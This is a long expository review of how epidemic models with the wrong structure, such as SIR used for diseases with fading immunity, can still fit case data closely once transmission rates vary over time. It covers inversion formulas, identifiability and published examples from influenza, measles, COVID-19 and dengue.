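# Structurally wrong epidemic models that fit data well

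## Epidemic models, calibration and the uses of a fitted model

An epidemic model is a set of equations, or a computer program, that describes how an infection moves through a population. Health agencies use such models to estimate how fast a disease is spreading and to compare policies. Modellers set the model's rates so that its output matches recorded cases. A close match may be less reassuring than it looks, because a model can leave out a real process and still match the record if its rates are free to change from week to week and compensate for the omission.

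Immunity to influenza fades, and a person who has recovered from one strain can catch another in the same season. In *Robust Inverse Reconstruction of Time-Varying Transmission Rates Across Model Structures*, Wang and Wang (2026) took weekly US reports of influenza-like illness from August 2013 to August 2018 and worked backwards to the transmission rate that would produce them under each of eight models. In one model recovered people stay immune for good, which Wang and Wang call less realistic for influenza. In another they become susceptible again the moment they recover. Both models reproduce the same case counts, because the method solves for whatever transmission rate gives that curve. The two transmission rates were also nearly identical, so the fit gives no reason to prefer either account of immunity. The choice still matters for next winter, because everyone who caught flu this year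 would be immune under the first model but susceptible again under the second.

### The SIR and SEIR equations

Both of those models are compartmental. A compartment is a group of people in the same state of health, and the oldest and simplest scheme, SIR, has three of them: susceptible (S), infectious (I) and recovered (R), which add up to the population N. Three equations give the rate at which each group grows or shrinks:

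dS/dt = −βSI/N,  dI/dt = βSI/N − γI,  dR/dt = γI

The term βSI/N is the rate of new infections. The transmission rate, β, is the number of people an infectious person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible. Because only a fraction S/N of the population is susceptible, each of the I infectious people infects βS/N people per day. The term is subtracted in the first equation and added in the second. The other term, γI, is the rate at which people stop being infectious, where γ is the recovery rate. When γ is constant, the mean infectious period is 1/γ, so a γ of 0.25 per day gives a mean of four days.

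Many infections have a delay between catching the disease and passing it on. The SEIR model puts an exposed compartment (E) in between, and Datta, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Framework for Epidemiological Modeling*, give it in its standard form:

dS/dt = −βSI/N,  dE/dt = βSI/N − σE,  dI/dt = σE − γI,  dR/dt = γI

Here σ is the rate at which exposed people become infectious, and 1/σ is the average delay.

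In both models nothing flows out of R, so they assume that immunity is permanent. This assumption is easy to overlook because no term in the equations represents it. To let immunity fade, a modeller subtracts a flow mR from the recovered group and adds it to the susceptible group, where 1/m is the average time that immunity lasts. This is called the SIRS model. Some term of this kind clearly matters for COVID-19. To explain why the United States had several waves a year, Rubin, Bushman and colleagues (2026) ran 125,000 simulations of a model in which protection declines gradually after recovery (*Seasonal forcing and waning immunity drive the sub-annual periodicity*). Waves kept recurring less than nine months apart when the half-life of immunity was under about 200 days, the decline was fairly steep and little protection remained in the long run.

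The structure of a model is the set of compartments it uses and the flows it allows between them. Its parameters are the numbers attached to those flows. SIRS differs in structure from SIR only in allowing a flow from the recovered compartment back to the susceptible one.

The reproduction number, also written R but unrelated to the recovered compartment, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. Its value when nearly everyone is susceptible is R0, which equals β/γ in the models above. Later in an epidemic, R is roughly β/γ multiplied by S/N, and infections grow while it stays above 1. Suppose β is 0.5 per day and γ is 0.25 per day, so that R0 is 2. If people keep their usual habits, R drops to 1 once half the population has left the susceptible group. It also drops to 1 if almost everyone is still susceptible but people have halved their contacts. Cases stop rising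 either way, but in the second epidemic R would return to 2 if people resumed their old habits.

### What surveillance records

A direct count of susceptible people would distinguish those two epidemics, but surveillance seldom provides one. According to *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice* (Brouwer, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2025), health departments mostly have data on hospital admissions, deaths and reported cases, which are typically people who had symptoms and sought a test or treatment. These data leave out unreported infections and the number of people still at risk.

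Actual infections can far outnumber reported cases. Brouwer and colleagues modeled the early spread of COVID-19 in Michigan using plausible ranges for the unknown quantities. Their central projection for six weeks after a single introduction was 4,100 reported cases and 54,000 actual infections a day. They also point out that case data alone cannot determine the ratio of infections to reported cases. A large population at risk with few infections reported gives the same case curve as a smaller population with more of them reported. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires other data, such as a serosurvey, which tests a sample of people for antibodies.

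Incidence, the number of new infections per unit of time, differs from prevalence, the number of people infected at a given moment. In the SIR model, incidence is βSI/N and prevalence is I. Case reports are closer to incidence, but modellers have sometimes used them as a stand-in for prevalence. In *Recovering the time-dependent transmission rate from infection data*, Pollicott, Wang and Weiss (2009) followed earlier studies and treated British measles notifications from 1948 to 1956 as prevalence. They then repeated the analysis with a correction for under-reporting, which nearly doubled the counts because the estimated reporting rate was 52%.

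### Calibration, and why the rates vary

Calibration means choosing parameter values so that the model's output matches observed data. The modeller picks a measure of mismatch and searches for the values that make it smallest. A simple measure is the sum of squared errors:

Σ [observed cases in week t − modelled cases in week t]²

Other measures of fit work the same way. Brouwer and colleagues use a likelihood, which scores how probable the recorded counts would be if the model were true, and add up the scores for cases, admissions and deaths. Whatever the measure, ordinary calibration adjusts only the numbers on the diagram's arrows, so it cannot add any flow in the real disease that the diagram is missing.

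This matters more because people mostly use calibrated models for more than describing the past. *Calibration of transmission-dynamic infectious disease models* (Dankwa, Cavalli and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 419 calibrated models of tuberculosis, HIV and malaria and found that the main purpose of 71% was to evaluate interventions.

With β and γ held constant, the SIR model produces one wave, which then dies out. Real epidemics rarely follow this pattern, and there are good reasons to replace the constant transmission rate with one that varies over time, β(t). People become cautious when deaths rise and relax later. Influenza peaks in winter and polio in summer, and measles follows the school calendar. A new variant may spread more easily than the old one. Policy changes too. *An integrated framework for building trustworthy data-driven epidemiological models* (Zhang, Ponce and colleagues,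 2021) divides New York City's first year of COVID-19 into seven stages, with breaks at events such as the stay-at-home order of March 22, 2020 and the return of indoor dining on September 30, and gives each stage its own transmission rate. Some modellers also let the recovery rate vary, as γ(t), for example because faster testing and isolation take infectious people out of circulation sooner.

When Datta and colleagues let both rates vary in a model of national COVID-19 data, the average absolute error fell by about four fifths, from 0.212 to 0.043 on their scale. Some of that gain presumably reflects real changes in behaviour, but some may come from β(t) compensating for processes unrelated to transmission. The error score cannot distinguish the two. Pollicott and colleagues proved that an SIR model with a suitable β(t) can match almost any infection curve perfectly.

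### Three ways for a model to be wrong

The simplest fault is a wrong parameter value. The model has the right transitions between compartments, but the rate of one is wrong, as when the infectious period is set to ten days and the true value is five. A model with this error can still fit the data well. *Ambiguity in identifying parameters of an SIR model* (Shayak, Jahedi and Yorke, 2026) reports indistinguishable fits to real epidemic data from extremely different parameter choices. In principle, though, an independent measurement of the infectious period would correct the value, and the rest of the model could stand.

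Other models have a structure that is impossible for any disease. Datta and colleagues, who study simulators written by AI, list examples from unchecked output in which people die of the disease straight from the susceptible compartment or "recover" without ever having had it. These faults are visible in the flow graph, the diagram of compartments and permitted transitions, so a reader who knows nothing about the particular outbreak can reject such a model before anyone fits it to data.

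The hardest fault to see is a structure that is possible but wrong for the disease being modelled. An SIR diagram with no path from R back to S suits measles, which normally leaves lifelong immunity, but not COVID-19. Someone who doesn't know how long immunity lasts can't spot this error in the diagram, and may not be able to spot it in the calibrated output either. When Datta and colleagues left the loss of immunity out of one graph, its cumulative curves were visibly wrong. With another faulty graph, flexible parameters partly hid the error and the curves looked reasonable. A similar ambiguity arises with a real pathogen in *Resurgence of large-scale influenza A (H1N1) outbreaks*, where different mixtures of changing transmission, fading immunity and vaccination can each account for a large resurgent outbreak.

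A common safeguard is sensitivity analysis, in which the modeller reruns the model over a range of parameter values to see how much the answer changes. This does little to guard against structural errors. Siegenfeld, Kollepara and Bar-Yam (2021), in *Modeling complex systems*, observe that it captures only the uncertainty in whatever the modeller chose to vary. They give the example of a model in which everyone mixes at random, where trying many transmission rates does nothing to correct the assumption about mixing. Similarly, running an SIR model a thousand times with different values of β leaves its assumption of permanent immunity unchanged.

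All models leave things out, and some omissions are nearly harmless. Siegenfeld and colleagues take an SEIR model with an average delay of 6 time units before infectiousness and an infectious period of 8, and replace it with an SIR model that has no exposed compartment and an infectious period of about 17. The two trajectories are almost the same, and the growth rate, R0 and final size of the epidemic agree exactly. However, 1/γ no longer measures how long anyone is infectious, so the simpler model would be misleading for deciding how long patients should isolate, though it would still work for estimating the total number of infections. Structural mis-specification therefore means a structure that omits, adds or misplaces a process that matters in the real epidemic, and what matters depends partly on the question.

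### Forecasts, scenario projections and counterfactuals

Modellers use fitted models to answer three kinds of question. A forecast is a prediction of what will happen, while a scenario projection is a prediction of what would happen if stated assumptions held. *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* (Runge, Shea and colleagues, 2024) describes forecasts as unconditional, because the forecaster has to include uncertainty about future behaviour and policy, and scenario projections as conditional, because the modeller fixes some of those conditions and usually gives no probability that they will occur. Brouwer and colleagues, for instance, fitted their model to six weeks of Michigan data up to April 5, 2021, and projected the following weeks with transmission unchanged, 25% higher and 25% lower.

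A counterfactual concerns an action other than the one taken. *An Integrated Framework for Process-Driven Model Construction in Disease Ecology* cites a study of the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic in livestock that compared the outcome under the actual culling policy with what would have happened without a cull. Scenarios and counterfactuals overlap, because a scenario whose assumptions do not come true becomes a counterfactual.

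Only the forecast can be scored directly against events. If a forecaster predicts 500 admissions next week and 800 people arrive, the error is 300. Howerton and Lessler (2025) explain in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds* that a scenario projection can't be tested this simply, because a gap between projection and outcome has two possible sources. The model may be wrong, or the world may have departed from the scenario. They write the observed gap as the sum of these two errors, which can cancel. Suppose a model projects 1,000 admissions if 80% of older people accept a vaccine, but only 70% accept it and 1,000 admissions follow. The projection looks perfect. But if 80% had accepted, there might have been 800 admissions, which would make the model 200 too high and the match a coincidence. Nobody can observe how many admissions 80% uptake would have produced, so that number has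 to be estimated, which requires further assumptions.

In practice, much scenario modeling goes unscored. In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) assessed a project in which several teams ran the same scenarios. They judged calibration only in weeks when a scenario had stayed close to reality, which made up 31% of the total. Brouwer and colleagues call mechanistic models "notoriously poor at forecasting" and say that they excel at scenarios. They may be right, but this is awkward for the field because failure is hardest to notice in scenario work.

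### Four views of a good fit

Some modellers regard free rates as a practical remedy, because β(t) compensates for much of what a model leaves out and still yields useful estimates. Wang and Wang lean towards this view. They found that transmission rates peaked and dipped at much the same times under all eight influenza models, and they support routine use of the method, including for assessing interventions. Others hold that a projection under a new policy needs the right mechanism however good the fit, since the policy may act on the very process that is missing. Datta and colleagues take this position, calling a correct graph essential for counterfactual reliability.

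Some researchers, more optimistic about the data, think that wrong models do leave traces in it and that modellers miss them because their tests of fit are too lenient. They would require more than a curve that passes through the points. Others doubt that anyone will find the right structure in time for it to be useful. They would run several models with different structures, as the Scenario Modeling Hub did, and report how much error the structures may contribute.

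These positions differ on three questions of fact. The first is whether a hidden structural error changes the answer to a policy question, or only changes the meaning of β(t) without changing the policy ranking. The second is whether surveillance data can expose the error at all. The third is whether people can catch it by inspecting the model's structure directly, including when an AI system wrote the simulator.

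## How a wrong structure can reproduce the data exactly

Wang and Wang worked backwards from recorded influenza cases to a transmission rate, which takes only a few lines of algebra. Under fairly mild conditions, the method succeeds even when the model's structure is wrong.

### Solving for the transmission rate

Let y(t) be daily incidence, and assume for the moment that surveillance catches every infection. New infections in the SIR model are the term βSI/N, so y can replace that term wherever it appears:

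dS/dt = −y,  dI/dt = y − γI

The transmission rate has dropped out. The first equation now gives the number of susceptible people on any date, which is the initial number S(0) minus everyone infected since. The second gives the number of infectious people. With S and I in hand, the modeller returns to the requirement that βSI/N equal y and rearranges it:

β(t) = N y(t) / [S(t) I(t)]

An SIR model that runs with this β(t) returns y(t) with no error at all.

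Nothing in the argument depends on permanent immunity. In the SIS model people become susceptible again as soon as they recover, so the first equation gains a term and becomes dS/dt = −y + γI. The equation for I stays the same, and so does the formula for β(t), with the new S in it. (These are the formulas of Wang and Wang, without their term for deaths.)

In a hypothetical city of 1 million, 1,000 people catch an infection every day and each stays infectious for four days, so 4,000 people are infectious at any moment. The infection leaves no immunity, so the right model is SIS, in which the susceptible group stays at 996,000 and the transmission rate β is constant at 0.251 per day. If a modeller wrongly uses SIR, which assumes that recovered people are immune, the model's susceptible group shrinks by 1,000 a day and β(t) has to rise to keep infections level. By day 498 it has doubled to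 0.502. Both models produce exactly 1,000 cases a day, but the SIR modeller would report that the transmission rate had doubled in 16 months when it had not changed.

Both models have the same I and the same equation for it, so the product βS must also be the same in both. If the wrong model has half the true number of susceptible people, its β is therefore twice the true one. The reproduction number, βS/(γN), is also the same in both models. It equals y/(γI), which in this city is exactly 1 every day. The constraint on βS also explains why Wang and Wang's influenza models gave nearly identical transmission rates with and without immunity. Both models assumed that every infection was reported, and the reported cases were too few to change S much.

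A delay before infectiousness takes one more step. Wang and Wang assume that the weekly counts include only people who have developed symptoms, and they place that moment at the exit from the exposed compartment, so that y = σE. The number of people in the exposed compartment is then y/σ, and the number entering it each day is dE/dt + σE, or y + (1/σ)dy/dt. This expression replaces y in the equation for S and in the formula for the transmission rate:

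β(t) = N [y + (1/σ) dy/dt] / (S I)

If cases are growing at a rate of 0.1 per day and the delay is two days, the extra term raises β(t) by about a fifth, and it lowers β(t) by about the same amount when cases fall at that rate. A modeller who leaves out the exposed compartment therefore still fits the data exactly, but with a somewhat different transmission rate.

*Extracting the time-dependent transmission rate from infection data* (Pollicott, Wang and Weiss, 2012), the published version of the 2009 measles study, gives the original derivation, which starts from prevalence. It rearranges the equation for I to get S in terms of β and the recorded curve, then substitutes this into the equation for S. This gives a differential equation for β(t) with an explicit solution. Pollicott and colleagues call the generality of the result "striking" and its proof "almost trivial". They also extend it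 to immunity that fades at a rate m. Their condition on the recorded curve does not involve m, so a curve that meets it for lifelong immunity also meets it for immunity of any length.

Building on the preprint, Hadeler published a version in 2011 that starts from S(0) instead of the initial transmission rate β(0), and another that accepts case notifications. Mummert (2012) compared the two procedures in *Studying the recovery procedure for the time-dependent transmission rate(s) in epidemic models* and showed that they give the same β(t). However, Mubayi, Pandey and colleagues (2021), in *Analytical Estimation of Data-Motivated Time-Dependent Disease Transmission Rate*, derived formulas for incidence and for prevalence and found that the estimated rates could vary widely with the type of data available.

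All these procedures need a starting value that the case record doesn't supply, and each choice gives a different β(t). Pollicott and colleagues tried four values of β(0), from 80 to 270, on the British measles notifications. With the two lower values, the transmission rate fluctuated around a steady level for eight years. With 230 it drifted upwards, and with 270 it rose quickly. A yearly cycle and a cycle matching the three school terms appeared in all four versions, so those findings look solid, but the long-term trend depended on the chosen β(0). Jagan, deJonge and colleagues (2020), in *Fast estimation of time-varying infectious disease transmission rates*, propose an iterative "peak-to-peak" technique that removes the sensitivity to S(0). However, the technique only finds a starting value and would not add a flow missing from the equations.

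### One free rate, one data series

Letting the recovery rate vary as well makes the ambiguity much worse if incidence is the only data series. The modeller can choose any positive γ(t), solve dI/dt = y − γ(t)I for the number of infectious people, and then compute the matching β(t) as before. In the city with 1,000 infections a day, the same flat case curve can come from an infectious period of four days, with 4,000 infectious people and a β of about 0.25, or from one of ten days, with 10,000 infectious people and a β of about 0.10.

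Suppose surveillance also records prevalence. This should help, since the modeller no longer has to infer I. But with γ(t) free, the second series only determines the second rate:

γ(t) = (y − dI/dt) / I

The numerator is the number of people who stopped being infectious that day. With this γ(t) and the β(t) from the earlier formula, the model matches both series exactly.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *A Time-dependent SIR model for COVID-19 with Undetectable Infected Persons*, calculated the model's two rates from China's daily counts of infected and recovered people. Dividing the day's recoveries by the number infected gives γ(t), and the day's new infections then give β(t). They used machine learning to extend both rates into the future and predicted the next day's confirmed cases with errors mostly under 3%. The exception was February 12, 2020, when Hubei province changed its definition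 of a confirmed case. They argue that their model offers physical insight that pure curve-fitting lacks. The forecasts are weak evidence for this, because small one-day errors mostly show that the two rates change slowly. A model in which recovered people had no immunity could have matched the same two series just as well.

*Time-continuous and time-discrete SIR models revisited* gives similar day-by-day formulas, in which both rates stay non-negative as long as the susceptible count never rises and the recovered count never falls. Fading immunity would violate both conditions in the real population, but a typical data set would still meet them because health agencies publish cumulative recoveries, which can't fall when someone loses immunity.

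Each free rate can therefore be adjusted to make the model match one data series. A general theorem in *General analytical condition to nonlinear identifiability and its application in viral dynamics* (2023) supports this way of counting. If the measurements are enough to reconstruct only some of a model's time-varying parameters, the remaining ones have infinitely many alternative values that give the same output. A further data series can test the model only if no free rate can be adjusted to fit it. Daily deaths, for example, test a model in which a constant share of infected people die, but once the modeller lets that share vary from week to week, the model will match the deaths too. The free rate must affect the series being matched, however, so adjusting β(t) does not correct a wrong ratio of deaths to infections.

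Many published models restrict how their rates vary, so a wrong structure can reproduce the data only approximately. Zhang and colleagues' model of New York City fitted a year of daily data with only seven values of the transmission rate β, one for each stage. In a model like that, a wrong structure may leave a visible misfit. Adding stages reduces the misfit and makes the structural error harder to notice.

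### Where compensation fails

In the city example, the wrongly chosen SIR model runs out of susceptible people on day 996, after which no transmission rate can produce new infections. Its β(t) grows without limit as that day approaches, and Mummert notes that the procedure can recover the rate only up to such a point. With incidence data, the main restriction on an SIR model is that cumulative infections must stay below S(0). If people can catch the disease repeatedly, cumulative infections will eventually reach S(0), but that may take years.

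A free reporting fraction can postpone the failure. Suppose surveillance records 250 cases a day. If the modeller assumes that it catches a quarter of infections, there are 1,000 infections a day, as in the example. If the reporting fraction rises to a half, there are only 500, and the susceptible group lasts about twice as long. Because the fraction can't exceed one, this adjustment fails only when total recorded cases exceed the number of people who were susceptible at the start.

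The reporting fraction may have almost no lower limit. *SI epidemic model applied to COVID-19 data in mainland China* (Demongeot, Griette and Magal, 2020) studied a first wave of about 67,000 reported cases in a country of 1.4 billion. Its model, which includes a recovery rate and is equivalent to SIR, could match the case curve with any reporting fraction from 100% down to a few per 100,000.

In the SEIR model, incidence also can't fall faster than at the rate σ, because the number of people entering the exposed compartment, y + (1/σ)dy/dt, can't be negative. People who have already caught the disease go on becoming infectious even if transmission stops overnight, so with an average delay of five days, cases can fall by at most about 75% in a week. If reports drop faster, perhaps because laboratories close for a holiday, the formula returns a negative transmission rate. *An Improved Inverse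 Method for Estimating Disease Transmission Rates in Low-Prevalence Epidemics* (2025) keeps the case curve above zero when cases are few by making it the exponential of a smooth function, but a steep enough fall would still give a negative rate.

Prevalence data put a similar limit on the SIR model. The number of infectious people can't fall faster than they recover, so dI/dt + γI has to stay positive. Demongeot and colleagues used this condition to cap the infectious period. Their fitted curve for China eventually falls at 0.145 per day, so the infectious period can be at most 1/0.145, or about seven days. (They print 3.3 days, which doesn't follow from their own figures and would rule out the five-day period that they show to be valid.) Any period shorter than seven days fits the curve equally well. They also tried ten days, which is too long. To their surprise, the model still reproduced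 the curve perfectly, but with a transmission rate that was negative for part of the time, which can't be seen from the fit alone.

Sometimes these limits are tight enough to be informative. Mummert simulated an epidemic whose transmission rate swung between 0.2 and 2.2, then tried to reconstruct that rate under different assumed recovery rates. Only values between about 0.97 and 1.07 times the true recovery rate worked for the whole period. With slower recovery, prevalence fell faster than the model allowed. With faster recovery, it took more infections to sustain the same prevalence, and the model ran out of susceptible people. But she had given the procedure the correct structure and S(0), and a larger S(0) would have raised the upper limit.

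### Two answers from one Omicron wave

With constant rates, the SIR model has no β(t) that can be adjusted to fit the data. Even then, a close fit leaves much undetermined, but the ambiguity is now about the parameter values within one structure rather than which structure is right.

Shayak and colleagues fitted the constant-rate SIR model to New York City's Omicron wave, using 84 days of smoothed case counts from November 28, 2021. They fixed the infectious period at a series of values and searched for the best R0, initial number infected and reporting scale for each. The relative error, which is the size of the discrepancies divided by the size of the data, stayed near 6% for every infectious period from 2.9 to 25.6 days. The fits at 2.9 and 25.6 days were slightly better than those at nearby values, and their curves nearly coincide.

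| | Shorter period | Longer period |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious period | 2.9 days | 25.6 days |
| R0 | about 1.5 | about 5.5 |
| Relative error | 0.064 | 0.059 |
| Share of population infected | 59% | 99.6% |
| Immunity threshold | 34% | 82% |
| Early growth rate, per day | 0.174 | 0.175 |
| Final rate of decline, per day | 0.130 | 0.038 |

For the shorter period, Shayak and colleagues give R0 as 1.523 in one place and 1.505 in another. The second value agrees with both the growth rate and the share infected. That share depends only on R0, because in an SIR epidemic the fraction s who escape infection satisfies ln s = −R0(1 − s). The immunity threshold, 1 − 1/R0, is the share of people who must be immune before infections decline at normal levels of contact. A health department that relied on the shorter-period fit would think protecting a third of the city was enough to prevent another such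 wave, whereas under the other fit it would need to protect more than four fifths.

The fits agree on the upswing because early growth depends on a combination of R0 and the infectious period. While nearly everyone is susceptible, cases grow at the rate (R0 − 1) divided by the infectious period. This rate is 0.505/2.9 for the shorter period and 4.48/25.6 for the longer one, both between 0.17 and 0.18 per day, so a low R0 with a short infectious period produces almost the same rise as a high R0 with a long one.

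The two fits differ in how many people were infected, but both match the total number of recorded cases because Shayak and colleagues multiply the modelled share infected by a free constant. This constant is the number of cases the city would have reported if everyone had caught the virus. It is 1.71 million in the first fit and 1.04 million in the second, so both fits give about 1 million reported cases. New York has about 8.8 million people, so the first fit implies roughly 5.2 million infections, of which 19% were reported, and the second implies nearly 8.8 million, of which 12% were reported.

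The curves diverge only in the tail, where cases eventually halve every five days in the first fit and every 18 days in the second. The tail has almost no effect on a least-squares fit. Daily cases peaked at about 42,000 and had fallen to 659 by the last day, so a 2% error at the peak adds more to the squared error than predicting zero cases on the last day.

The obvious remedy is to measure the tail directly, which Shayak and colleagues did by reading the rates of growth and decline from the straight parts of a logarithmic plot. This gave a third set of estimates, an R0 of 3.5 and an infectious period of 10.1 days, which would put the immunity threshold at about 72%. On this plot early cases grew at about 0.25 per day, well above the roughly 0.17 of the fitted curves. Evidently the wave did not follow the constant-rate equations closely under any parameters, even though the fits look good.

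Wrong models can fit well even when the data have no reporting quirks. Shayak and colleagues also generated a noise-free epidemic from the SIR model, with an R0 of 2 and an infectious period of 7 days, and then fitted the model to it assuming a period of 20 days. The fit gave an R0 of 3.8 with a relative error of only 1.2%, but 97.5% of people caught the disease in the fitted epidemic, against 80% in the true one. They also proved that for any R0 above 1, some SIR wave has the same total cases, average date and spread around that date as a given outbreak. The modeller can match the spread by changing the infectious period, the average date by shifting the wave in time, and the total by rescaling its height.

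### Structural and practical identifiability

A parameter is identifiable if the data can determine its value. Massonis, Banga and Villaverde (2020), in *Structural Identifiability and Observability of Compartmental Models of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, distinguish two ways this can fail. Structural non-identifiability comes from the equations and the choice of what to measure, so it would remain even with perfect data. Practical non-identifiability occurs when the available data contain too little information.

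Shayak and colleagues prove that the parameters in the New York case are structurally identifiable. Their proof uses what they call the decay-growth ratio, the final rate of decline divided by the initial rate of growth. In the SIR model, this ratio depends only on R0, and each value of R0 gives a different ratio. A perfect record of an entire SIR epidemic would therefore be enough to calculate R0 from the ratio and then the infectious period from the growth rate. Software checks give the same result. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* finds both constant rates identifiable from incidence, and *A Practical Identifiability Criterion Leveraging Weak-Form Parameter Estimation* finds them identifiable from prevalence.

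Nobody has such a record, and in practice 84 days of counts could not separate 2.9 days from 25.6. The problem is worse during an outbreak, when officials most need the numbers, because the tail hasn't happened yet. Early growth depends only on β − γ. *A modified Susceptible-Infected-Recovered model for observed under-reported incidence data* shows that it is also unaffected by the fraction of cases surveillance catches, so a modeller can't estimate that fraction until the susceptible group has visibly shrunk. In the simulations of *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (2026), early data constrained β well when it was the only unknown, but much less well when the modeller had to estimate β and γ together. The SEIR model needed longer records still. Some confidence intervals from short records were narrow but missed the true value, so a modeller can't count on a bad estimate having a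 wide interval.

Even the structural result for New York depends on assuming that everyone was susceptible at the start. *Identifiability and Observability Analysis for Epidemiological Models* (2025) drops that assumption and models surveillance that detects an unknown fraction k of infected people. Perfect data then determine only γ, the product βS(0) and the ratio β/k. These are enough to calculate how fast the epidemic can spread at the outset, but not how many people were at risk or how many infections went undetected.

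When β(t) and γ(t) are both free and the only data are incidence, the failure is structural, because even a perfect record would allow infinitely many pairs of rates. An independent measurement also rules out less in this case than it would in New York. If clinical studies showed that people with Omicron are infectious for about a week, that would rule out both of the New York fits. In the city with 1,000 infections a day, the same kind of study could confirm the four-day infectious period, but SIR and SIS would both still match every case.

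Identifiability also describes parameters within a model structure that the analyst has already assumed. A modeller could fit an SIR model to a disease that people catch repeatedly, find every parameter identifiable and obtain precise estimates of quantities that mean little. Comparing structures is a separate task, and it is easier if the rates are constant, because the SIR and SIRS models then produce different curves. *Identifiability and Observability Analysis for Epidemiological Models* proposes ways to distinguish them in theory, but finds that doing so is difficult early in an epidemic when surveillance detects only some infections. At that stage few people have recovered, and even fewer have lost their immunity.

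## First view: free rates usefully absorb what a model leaves out

Case counts often aren't enough to determine a model's structure, but health officials still need to know whether an epidemic is speeding up. Modellers who take the first view keep the structure simple and let β(t) absorb the effects of what it leaves out.

The best argument for free rates is that the omissions change over time, often in ways nobody could have written into the model beforehand. In the winter of 2010–11, the United Kingdom had an unexpected third wave of pandemic H1N1 influenza, although few people were still susceptible. A compartmental model could explain the wave if the virus had become substantially more transmissible, perhaps because it had evolved or the weather was very cold. Cazelles, Champagne and Dureau (2018) give this example in *Accounting for non-stationarity in epidemiology by embedding time-varying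 parameters in stochastic models* and argue that data are usually too scarce to support a model containing every such influence. A time-varying rate can capture their combined effect, and the modeller can look for the causes afterwards.

A constant transmission rate is hard to defend. In *The Paradox of Neglecting Changes in Behavior*, Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2025) fitted a constant-rate model to COVID-19 deaths in 30 US locations from March to July 2020, along with three versions in which transmission falls as deaths rise. They conclude that the constant-rate model misestimates how transmissible the virus is and how many people it will eventually infect. Estimating a time-varying transmission rate β(t) or the reproduction number from surveillance counts is now routine, and *Conformalized Physics-Informed Weak Regression for Parameter Estimation in Epidemic Models* (2026) calls it "the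 central inverse problem of epidemic monitoring".

### A transmission rate that follows a random walk

Cazelles and colleagues assume almost nothing about how the transmission rate moves. Its logarithm follows a random walk in continuous time:

d log β(t) = σ dB(t)

Here dB(t) is a small random step, and the volatility σ sets how large the steps tend to be. Using the logarithm keeps β(t) positive. Unlike the exact inversion formulas, this method allows for noise in the case counts, so the fitted curve need not pass through every point. The method simulates thousands of epidemics, each with its own random path for β(t). After each observation, it drops the simulations that predicted the observation badly and copies those that predicted it well. The surviving paths give an estimate of β(t) and a range of uncertainty.

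To test the method, Cazelles and colleagues simulated epidemics from an SIRS model in which immunity lasts seven years on average. In the harder test, the true transmission rate had a yearly cycle and a three-year cycle. They then fitted three versions of the model and measured the typical (root mean square) error of each:

| Version fitted | Error in incidence | Error in β(t) | Error in reproduction number |
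|---|---|---|---|
| Both cycles (the true form) | 4.80 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Yearly cycle only | 5.21 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Free β(t) | 4.83 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The version with only a yearly cycle fitted incidence just 8% worse than the free version, but its error in β(t) was more than three times as large. Its uncertainty range for β(t) was also much narrower, so a modeller who relied on it would have been confident and wrong. (A published *Correction* (2019) to the paper fixes some notation, a formula in a caption and a sentence about prior assumptions, none of which affects these results.)

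This is good evidence that a free rate works better than a wrong formula for the rate. However, all three versions had the right compartments and the return flow from recovered to susceptible, so the only error was in the shape of β(t), which a free β(t) can correct. Cazelles and colleagues discuss, but don't test, models that contain mechanisms that don't exist. They write that β(t) will still compensate but "it will be harder to interpret". An SIR model of a disease that leaves no immunity arguably belongs here, since it includes a group of protected people who don't exist.

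They also applied the method to dengue in Phnom Penh from 2002 to 2013, using an SEIR model with a single strain and no mosquitoes. The model described all 12 years accurately. The transmission rate, β(t), peaked one or two months before cases did, which they suggest could help in a warning system. They attribute the delay to the time the virus needs to develop inside the mosquito, but some delay would appear anyway, because cases keep growing after β(t) peaks until the reproduction number falls below 1. Their predictions of β(t) from monthly temperatures worked over a few years but not over the whole period, so the relationship with climate was not stable enough for long-range prediction.

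Letting the transmission rate β vary also removes evidence that could have shown a model to be wrong. *Fractional Order or False Memory* (2026) simulated 120-day outbreaks from a variant of SIR in which the rates of change depend on the epidemic's past, and a number called the order sets the strength of this memory. The true order was 0.9. When β was constant, a model with order 0.8 fitted much worse than one with the true order, by a median of 1,273 on a standard measure of misfit. The gap shrank to 120 when β could take eight separate values, and it would vanish if β could change every day. Ordinary SIR, which has no memory, still fitted far worse with eight values, so a moderately flexible rate does not hide every error.

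### Why the influenza models agree

Wang and Wang made the broadest comparison of structures. Their eight influenza models cover every combination of three choices: whether recovery brings immunity, whether there is an exposed compartment and whether there is a vaccinated one. They assumed an infectious period of seven days, an incubation period of two days and a vaccine that halves the risk of infection. Across five US seasons, the peaks and troughs of β(t) lined up in all eight models, but the levels differed. Adding an exposed compartment raised β(t). Adding vaccination also raised it, because when some people are harder to infect, the transmission rate must be higher to produce the same number of cases.

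The close match between SIS and SIR is the weakest test of this view, because too few cases were reported to separate the two models' susceptible counts. In a population of 320 million, about 29 million people would have to recover before the two transmission rates differed by 10%.

Wang and Wang do not report the susceptible counts, but their two curves nearly coincide, so recoveries must have stayed far below those counts. In effect, the comparison did not extend to a stage where immunity would matter. Their stated limitations include treating reported cases as true incidence, and they leave incomplete reporting to future work.

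The measles comparison has a similar weakness. Wang and Wang kept one model structure and tried five formulas for the rate of new infections, using weekly reports from England and Wales for 1950–52. One formula, for example, replaces the usual βSI with βSI/(1 + αI), which slows transmission when many people are infectious. The curves for β(t) overlap almost completely. But I, the infectious share of the population, started at 0.003, and α was at most 0.5, so the new denominator was initially no more than 1.0015. Even if a tenth of the population had been infectious at once, the denominator would have changed β(t) by at most 5%.

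A more demanding test replaced I with a power of I. At the starting value, raising the power from 0.5 to 1 multiplies β(t) by about 18, yet the peaks and troughs still fell on the same dates. This is better evidence that the timing can stay the same when the level changes a lot.

Wang and Wang also prove a condition under which two such curves must rise and fall together. One curve equals the other multiplied by a correction factor, and the condition is that this factor never changes faster, in percentage terms, than β(t). This usually fails at a peak, where β(t) briefly stops changing, so the peak normally moves a little, or a lot if the factor changes quickly.

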